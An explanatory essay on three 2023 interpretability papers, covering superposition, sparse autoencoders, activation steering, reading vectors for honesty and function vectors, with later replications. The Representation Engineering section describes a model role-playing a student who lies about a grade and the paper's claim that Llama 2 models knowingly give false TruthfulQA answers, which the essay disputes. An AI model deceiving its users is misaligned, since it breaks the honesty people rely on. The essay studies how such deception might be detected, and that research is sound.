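# Mechanistic interpretability in October 2023: Towards Monosemanticity, Representation Engineering and Function Vectors

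## Why did researchers want something other than neurons to study?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by breaking the computation into parts. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. The neuron is the natural unit to study, but it turned out to be a poor one in language models, and in October 2023 three papers offered replacements. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, split one layer of a very small language model into thousands of learned parts. Andy Zou and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering*, looked in much larger models for a single direction that represents a chosen concept, such as honesty. Eric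 Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors that make a model carry out a task.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a simple function (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and outputs one number, its activation. Neurons come in layers, and the activations of a layer on a given input form a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them for a layer of 512 neurons).

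A direction is a fixed pattern of weights across the neurons of a layer. The dot product of an activation vector and this pattern, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products, measures how far the vector points along the direction. Adding a multiple of the pattern to the vector shifts it along the direction. A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0, so researchers who study directions can still study neurons, along with many other candidates.

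Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The model predicts the next token from the final vector. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions and add their outputs to the stream independently of each other. The second is a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

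The residual stream has no neurons of its own, which is by itself a reason to study something other than neurons. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every set of weights that reads from it or writes to it, gives a model that behaves identically. There is therefore no special reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to mean anything. The stream is also crowded, because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

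### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The MLP blocks do have neurons, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When such a neuron is active, an observer cannot tell from it alone which of its triggers is present. Switching it off does not isolate the role of one trigger either, because that disturbs whatever the model does with any of them.

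The favoured explanation was superposition, a hypothesis set out in an earlier paper from the Anthropic group, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons that can take negative values, and the network has to track three features: Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. It represents them with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. When a feature is present at strength 1, the network adds that feature's direction to the activation vector. A later layer reads the features back by taking the dot product of the vector with each direction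 and setting negative results to zero.

| What is present | Activations of the two neurons | Dot products (Korean, HTTP, citations) | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean and HTTP | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When Korean text is the only feature present, the cut-off removes the two false readings of −0.5, so all three features are read correctly. When two features are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the layer holds the same vector as when none are.

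So the scheme is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any of these features has more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, more than half of the inputs with any of them have more than one, and the readings are mostly wrong. Both neurons in the example are also polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second's activation rises for HTTP requests and falls for citations.

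Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind on their own. They trained networks to compress artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstruct them. When there were five features, usually present, and only two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, networks began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best layout is the equilateral triangle above. The cut-off matters as much as the rarity, because a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

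The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one proposed cause. If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature. But polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Four situations, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower loss is better, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

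### Looking for a full list of features

Elhage and colleagues wanted to undo superposition for safety reasons. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to rule out whole kinds of behaviour, such as deliberate deception, and catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. One approach was to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this for some time but gave up because neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one was allowed to be active at a time.

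The other route was to take an ordinary model and recover the directions afterwards. This is an old mathematical problem, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. Given many vectors, the task is to find a large set of directions such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. Researchers had already used such methods on word vectors and, in 2021, on a 12-layer transformer, though for the transformer they looked for fewer directions than the model had dimensions.

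*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, December 2022) reported that a simple tool, the sparse autoencoder, might be enough. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are also called "features", in the hope that each stands for one thing. The researchers tested the method on artificial data built from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered these directions almost completely, even when it could learn up to eight times as many as existed. For this to work, the pressure towards few active features had to be within a range spanning roughly a factor of ten.

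Their results on a real language model, a small one with six layers, were inconclusive. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so the researchers relied on three indirect signs that had identified good settings on the artificial data. All three looked different on real activations. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, when they should have contained similar ones. One of the researchers later wrote that the autoencoders had probably been trained too little. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model whose residual stream was only 256 numbers wide, since many readers took it too seriously.

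In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, including Sharkey, got better results with real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, language models with 70 and 410 million parameters. To grade a feature, they had GPT-4 read passages that activate it and describe what it responds to. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

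On samples of 150, the features scored well above single coordinates of the stream, random directions, and two standard statistical methods for splitting up data, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). But the lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the gain was minimal in the last layer. The scores were also not high in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

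The experiments in which Cunningham and colleagues edited the model seem more persuasive, because they test whether the features affect its output. One used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. Replacing the values of selected features with those from a matching sentence about Vanessa moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence, with fewer edits than PCA needed. Another feature responded to some apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. Separate features responded to the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't".

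### Starting from a chosen concept

Other researchers picked a concept and looked for the direction that represents it in the model's activations, rather than trying to list all of the model's features. This takes much less work, but it can't find anything the researchers didn't think to look for.

The best-known early result concerns word vectors, the lists of numbers that a simple network learns for each word. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to that of "queen", as if a fixed direction stood for gender. The effect is real but less tidy than its fame suggests. In their tests, the search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question. On almost 20,000 such puzzles, counting only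 exact matches, one of the paper's two new designs answered 55% of those about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

Linear probes applied a similar idea to the inner layers of a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a simple classifier to predict a label from one layer's activations without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. A successful probe shows that a layer holds information about the label in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses the information, or even that training put it there. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers alone brought the error down from 8% to 2%.

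Adding a direction to a running model and watching the output is a more direct test. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) traces this technique to Subramani and colleagues, who in 2022 used "steering vectors" to change the text a model produced without changing its weights. They found each vector by optimisation. In August 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed theirs by subtraction in *Activation Addition*.

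To make the language model GPT-2-XL more loving, researchers ran it once on the word "Love" and once on "Hate", recording the residual stream at the same layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and multiplied the difference by a chosen factor. Then they added the result to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt, "I hate you because". The model had continued this prompt with an insult before the change, but now it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

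A more systematic test added a vector made from the word "weddings" at each layer in turn and sampled 200 completions of a neutral prompt for each. Layer six worked best, with over 90% of completions containing a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector. The vector made a negligible difference on a set of general-knowledge questions. Nobody had trained GPT-2-XL to handle such additions, so the result is decent evidence that later layers act on directions in the residual stream.

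Turner and colleagues still had to choose the layer and strength by trying combinations, and a vector from one pair of prompts also reflects incidental details of their wording. In December 2023, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced that noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs.

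## What did Towards Monosemanticity do, and how well has it held up?

Bricken and colleagues split a whole layer into features and then worked out what each one responded to, rather than picking concepts in advance. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. With only one layer, the MLP's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token, so a feature's effect on the predictions is easy to calculate. Using such a simple model also makes it less certain that the results hold for deeper models, although Cunningham and colleagues had already found interpretable features in some.

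### How the autoencoder works

The researchers ran the model on 40 million passages, recorded the MLP activation vectors at 250 token positions in each, and trained sparse autoencoders on about 8 billion of them. The learned dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns the one with 4,096 features, eight per neuron.

The autoencoder approximates each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions:

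x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a list of 512 weights scaled to length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, which sets how much of that direction goes into the sum, and b is a fixed vector that is the same for every input. The part that calculates the activations, the encoder, uses this formula:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The encoder subtracts b from the input, takes the dot product with a detection pattern wᵢ, adds a constant cᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The detection pattern can differ from the direction dᵢ, which helps when two features have similar directions, because the encoder can make their detection patterns less similar to avoid confusing the two features.

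Training minimises the average of this loss, where x̂ is the reconstruction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty, pushes activations towards zero, so a feature stays active only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the weighted penalty. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.

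The penalty also distorts the autoencoder's estimates of feature strength. If a single feature is present with true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. So the autoencoder underestimates features stronger than λ/2 and misses weaker ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an attempt to fix this with a penalty that levels off for strong activations. Reconstructions improved for a given number of active features, but the features became much harder to interpret.

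During training, some features stop responding to any input. The researchers reset these features four times, pointing them at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They had considered more powerful dictionary learning methods, but worried that these might recover information that the model can't access. They instead used an autoencoder, whose encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer.

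The choice of squared error also matters because next-token prediction can favor neurons with two meanings, while under squared error, units with one meaning can do as well or sometimes better. The squared-error loss also doesn't include the model's predictions, so a feature's effect on those predictions is an independent check on its supposed meaning.

### A feature for Arabic script

The paper's most detailed example is a feature that responds to Arabic script. To test it, the researchers measured how much likelier a piece of text is to occur in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. They based this measure on Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, which gives each script its own ranges of codes.

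Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature was active on exactly those. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with the independent measure.

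The feature's effects fit the same interpretation. When the researchers ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens in a passage and a higher probability to a full stop, which many scripts share. When they fixed the feature at its highest observed value and had the model continue "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the generated text matched the Arabic interpretation.

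No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The researchers looked at the 20 texts that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity most closely matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons.

Bricken and colleagues say they chose this feature, and those for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols), because they were easy to test. A short program can recognise these kinds of text, but not, say, writing about fantasy games. The measures are still imperfect. The base64 feature's correlation with its measure is only 0.38, which the researchers attribute mostly to the measure also counting other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, that have their own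 feature. These examples show that the method can find features with one clear meaning, but they are little evidence of how common such features are.

### Are typical features as clear?

For a fairer sample, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. The text samples covered the full range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when only their strongest activations are examined. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

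The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater from the project, who scored 162 features and neurons. The comparison also leaves out 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 features, which were either never active in a large sample or active less than once in a million examples. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones, so some features may point slightly in the wrong direction.

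The researchers then had Anthropic's language model Claude test many more features, using the same kind of explain-and-predict test as Cunningham and colleagues. Claude did significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also judged whether a feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

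Automated explanations have turned out to be weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023. In a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder on its activations. They found many features for single tokens but could make little sense of the others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on GPT-2 with random weights, and explanations of its features could still score highly. A high-scoring explanation therefore does not show that the feature reflects something the model learned. Evidence from ablating features and fixing them at high values is harder to dismiss.

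Towards Monosemanticity measured how much of the MLP layer's effect the features account for by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and 94.5% when the autoencoder had 131,072 features. Both figures include the contribution of features that nobody can interpret, and the last few per cent may depend on a very large number of rare features.

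### Nanda's replication and the rarely active features

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the main results of Towards Monosemanticity in October 2023 on an openly available one-layer model. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. About 92% of them drew on many neurons rather than ten or fewer.

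However, more than half of his features were active on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Almost all of these had nearly the same detection pattern, although their directions dᵢ differed, and on one input 95% of them were active together. Nanda could not work out what the pattern meant. It appeared again when he trained another autoencoder from different random starting weights, so he thought it was probably a property of the model rather than an accident of the autoencoder's training.

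In February 2024 Anthropic offered a more mundane explanation. These features had never learned a useful direction, so training pushed their activations down whenever they became active. Some of the transformer's neurons are weakly active across the whole dataset, and they give the encoder a steady signal because it subtracts b from its input. Encoder weights with the opposite sign to that signal act like an extra negative constant, and all the failed features ended up with this same pattern of weights. If this explanation is right, a pattern can reappear from one training run to the next without representing any concept.

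### What happens when the dictionary grows?

The dictionary with 512 features has one for base64, the one with 4,096 has three, and the one with 16,384 has many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Of the three in the 4,096-feature dictionary, one responds more to letters and another more to digits. This difference helps prediction because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. The feature puzzled them until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

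Towards Monosemanticity conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of it. If so, the exact size of a dictionary matters less than it might seem.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features form a complete list of basic units. Most of their work used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing something, or got worse, which meant the new feature duplicated existing ones and could replace them.

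Larger dictionaries divided existing features more finely and also added new information. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". This fits the conjecture reasonably well, since a small summary has to leave things out. The conjecture fits less well with the finding that some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones, as if they were combinations of them.

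The L1 penalty is a reason to expect features for combinations of properties. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, with perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square". For a blue square, two separate features with activation 1 have a total penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with activation √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary therefore gets a lower penalty with nine features for the combinations than with six for the colours and shapes, although the nine carry no more information.

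Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. It learned 2,304 broader components and used about four to rebuild each feature. The components of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time.

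This is good evidence that many features are not basic units of the dictionary. It does not show which features the model uses, and the components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. Bricken and colleagues had discussed a similar case, features for the word "the" in physics texts, and accepted that the penalty might favour such narrow features. But a model with only separate features for "the" and for physics would have to add their effects on the next token, while a single combined feature allows a sharper prediction, so the model may really use some combinations. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

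Two replies from 2026 attribute feature splitting to the method rather than the model. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". On this view, the split into three base64 features isn't evidence that the model lacks a general base64 feature.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) goes further and defends the idea of basic features. It proves that if such features exist and each input uses only a few of them, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones under certain conditions. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. This prediction held up fairly well on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

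Peng and colleagues also found broad features that disappeared and came back. A feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest, so features may split mainly because too few are allowed to be active. This is encouraging for the 2023 conjecture, but they did not test models that generate text.

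### Do different training runs find the same features?

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed, and trained a separate dictionary on it. The neurons of two separately trained models do not correspond, so the researchers compared when features were active. The activations of the two models' Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91. Across all features, the median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers took this as evidence of universality, the idea that different models learn the same features. Part of the gap may arise because there are eight times as many features as neurons, which gives each feature more possible matches.

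Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed much less and reported far less agreement. They varied only the autoencoder's random seed, keeping the model, the data and the data's order the same. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the detection patterns and the directions both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

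By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,072 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a universal list of what the model uses.

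The 2023 and 2025 figures are not directly comparable, because one study compared activations and the other compared weights. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct perfectly. The two measures seem to disagree less in practice. Leask and colleagues found them closely related in two of their GPT-2 dictionaries, for features whose directions were already fairly close.

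Agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose's main figures come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. They found more agreement with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design used in 2023. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 features and counting a feature as found again if another run had one with a similar direction. The JumpReLU autoencoders in the table learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

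| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Found in at least 95% of other runs | Found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The 2023 design is therefore the most repeatable of the three, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. It would probably score higher in Paulo and Belrose's test than the low figures they reported.

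Unstable features, the ones that fail to reappear in other runs, also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and the model's predictions still worsened much less. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. But the unstable features from one run together span much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they are not pure noise.

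The researchers showed how this can happen by simulating 100 true features, 20 of them in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. In such a case, an autoencoder may be unable to determine which set is right.

Others think better methods can remove much of the disagreement. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different TopK runs on a language model. Because this is an average, a sizeable minority of features may still not match. In their tests on artificial data, TopK recovered the true features far better than the 2023 design (0.97 against 0.63), although it was the less stable of the two on GPT-2. But in those tests the autoencoder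 was given the correct number of features, and TopK was set to the exact number active at once, which nobody knows for a real model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the one-step encoder with a separate search for the best few features on each input, and reports more consistent dictionaries on several vision and language models.

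## How did Representation Engineering and Function Vectors work?

Representation Engineering and Function Vectors each looked for one vector at a time, for a concept or task chosen in advance. Both used models of up to 70 billion parameters.

### Reading a concept

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, extracted directions for concepts such as truthfulness and risk. First, they put a set of texts into a template that asks about the concept. For truthfulness, the template contains a question and a possible answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Second, they ran the model on each text and recorded its activations at the last token, just before it would give a judgement. Third, they paired the texts, subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair, scaled the differences to the same length and ran PCA on them. They used the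 first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, as the concept's reading vector.

This works best when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept, because the concept then accounts for most of the variation. But random pairs often worked well enough, and 5 to 128 texts usually sufficed. A new text's score is the dot product of the reading vector with the model's activations on it.

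For a behaviour such as honesty, both prompts in a pair contain the same statement, but one first asks the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest person. The researchers record activations at every token of the statement. The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions in over 90% of new examples. This is a fairly easy test, since the prompt contains the instruction.

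In a harder test, the model had a reason to lie: it played a student who had secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and now had to report a grade. The dishonesty score rose when the model claimed a B+ instead of its real D-, but also when the model was only discussing what a lie would achieve. A similar indicator for immorality reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text, and Zou and colleagues acknowledged that it may not reliably track intent.

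Representation Engineering also compared ways of finding a direction, using pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other. Logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe, was the most accurate at picking the more pleasant scenario, but adding its direction to the activations hardly changed the model's text. Adding the PCA direction did change the text, and removing it affected the model's accuracy.

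### Changing the model's behaviour

Zou and colleagues tried three ways of controlling a model. The simplest adds the reading vector to the activations, much as in activation addition, so every input gets the same shift.

A contrast vector depends on the input. The model processes the same question twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". The contrast vector is the difference between the two sets of activations. The researchers add it while the model processes the question again without either instruction. They start at the earliest layer they want to change and work upwards, because each change alters the activations in later layers. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary run.

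The third method, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), moves that cost into training. It attaches a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the model's attention layers. Training adjusts the adapter to minimise the distance between the adapted model's activations and this target:

r + αc + βv

Here r is the original model's activation vector, c is the contrast vector, v is an optional reading vector, and α and β set the strengths of c and v. For honesty, the researchers left out the reading vector (β = 0) and trained for only 40 to 80 steps. The adapter can then be merged into the model's weights, so it adds no computation per answer.

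A vector can also be used in different ways. The table shows three operations on a layer of two neurons, with v = (1, 0).

| Operation | Formula | Result for r = (3, 1) | Result for r = (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | r + v | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Amplifying | r + sign(r · v) v | (4, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Projecting out | r − (r · v / ‖v‖²) v | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding v pushes the model towards the concept on every input, while amplifying strengthens whichever tendency is already there, towards the concept or away from it. Projecting out removes the component along v, which helps test whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

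The paper's headline result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Control with the contrast vector raised the multiple-choice accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 13B by 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9% to 54.0%. The adapter reached 47.5%, the reading vector 42.4% and a variant of activation addition 38.8%. Zou and colleagues report that asking for truthful answers in the prompt did not help.

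Some other effects were smaller. In a set of text-based games, an adapter trained to reduce immorality and power-seeking lowered the 7B model's immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and barely changed its game reward.

### Are the models lying on TruthfulQA?

Zou and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to compare models' answers with what can be read from their activations, without changing the models. The standard method picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. A second method asks the model to rate each option's truthfulness using seven set phrases. A third scores each option with a reading vector, and the researchers repeated it with three small sets of example texts.

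| Method | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 2 Chat 13B | Llama 2 Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| Rating in words | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Reading vector, worst set of examples | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% |
| Reading vector, best set of examples | 58.9% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

Representation Engineering concluded that the low standard scores largely reflect dishonesty, with the model "knowingly" giving answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. It also suggested that larger models may be less honest, because the largest model had the lowest standard score but the highest scores on the other two measures.

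This inference seems too strong, because standard scoring may not measure belief. The probability of an answer depends partly on how common its wording is, and a model that assigns high probability to a popular misconception may be predicting what people write. In the control experiments, the researchers summed the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, which also tends to favour short answers.

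Asking for ratings in words closes most of the gap between standard scoring and the reading vectors in the two larger models. For the 70B model, ratings recover 29.3 of the 39.9 points between standard scoring and the best reading vector. For the 13B model, they do slightly better than one of the three reading vectors. If these models were withholding information, it would be odd if a request for a rating produced it. Ratings barely help the 7B model, but a small model may be bad at using the scale.

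The reading vector also depends on labelled examples, so it isn't a neutral record of the model's beliefs. PCA itself needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and every layer has its own direction. Representation Engineering used small sets of labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer, in one case 25 questions from a different benchmark. This is reasonable, but it selects a direction that agrees with correct answers, which doesn't show that the model believes them. The choice of layer also affects accuracy. With the third set of examples, the best layer in hindsight would have given the 13B model 64.2% instead of 54.2%. On other benchmarks, a few runs did much worse than average when the first component captured some superficial property of the examples.

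The readings can also change when the prompt includes a user's guess at the rating. In the 13B model, the guess lowered the reading vector's accuracy from 49.7% to 37.8%, and it lowered the accuracy of the model's ratings in words by about as much. Reading the activations at a token inside the word "truthfulness" instead of at the last token avoided the drop. It is unclear why the activations at one position, and not the other, should count as the model's real opinion.

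Finally, a similar gap appears on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam where there is little reason to suspect lying. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 52.4% when it answered after seeing a few examples and 72.1% when its answers were chosen with a reading vector. The experiments are good evidence that models hold information about correctness that they don't fully use in their answers, but calling this dishonesty requires evidence about why they don't use it.

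### Finding the heads that carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model can continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The researchers searched among attention heads for the activations that determine which task the model does, since attention heads move information from the examples to the position where the model answers.

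The search has four steps:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that the examples no longer show the task, and record the probability that the model gives to the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record the probability again.
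4. Subtract the first probability from the second, and average this difference over many prompts and tasks.

For example, if one head's average output raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 12%, its effect on that prompt is 7 percentage points. Because the researchers change only one head, the increase must come from that head's output.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues kept the ten heads with the largest effects. Most of these are in the model's early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The sum of the ten heads' average outputs on a task is the task's function vector. The same ten heads are used for every task, so function vectors differ only because the heads' outputs differ between tasks.

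To test a vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, at the last token of a prompt with no examples. GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Todd and colleagues report similar results when they include the other questions. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave GPT-J only 9.5%, so selecting the heads made a large difference.

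The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

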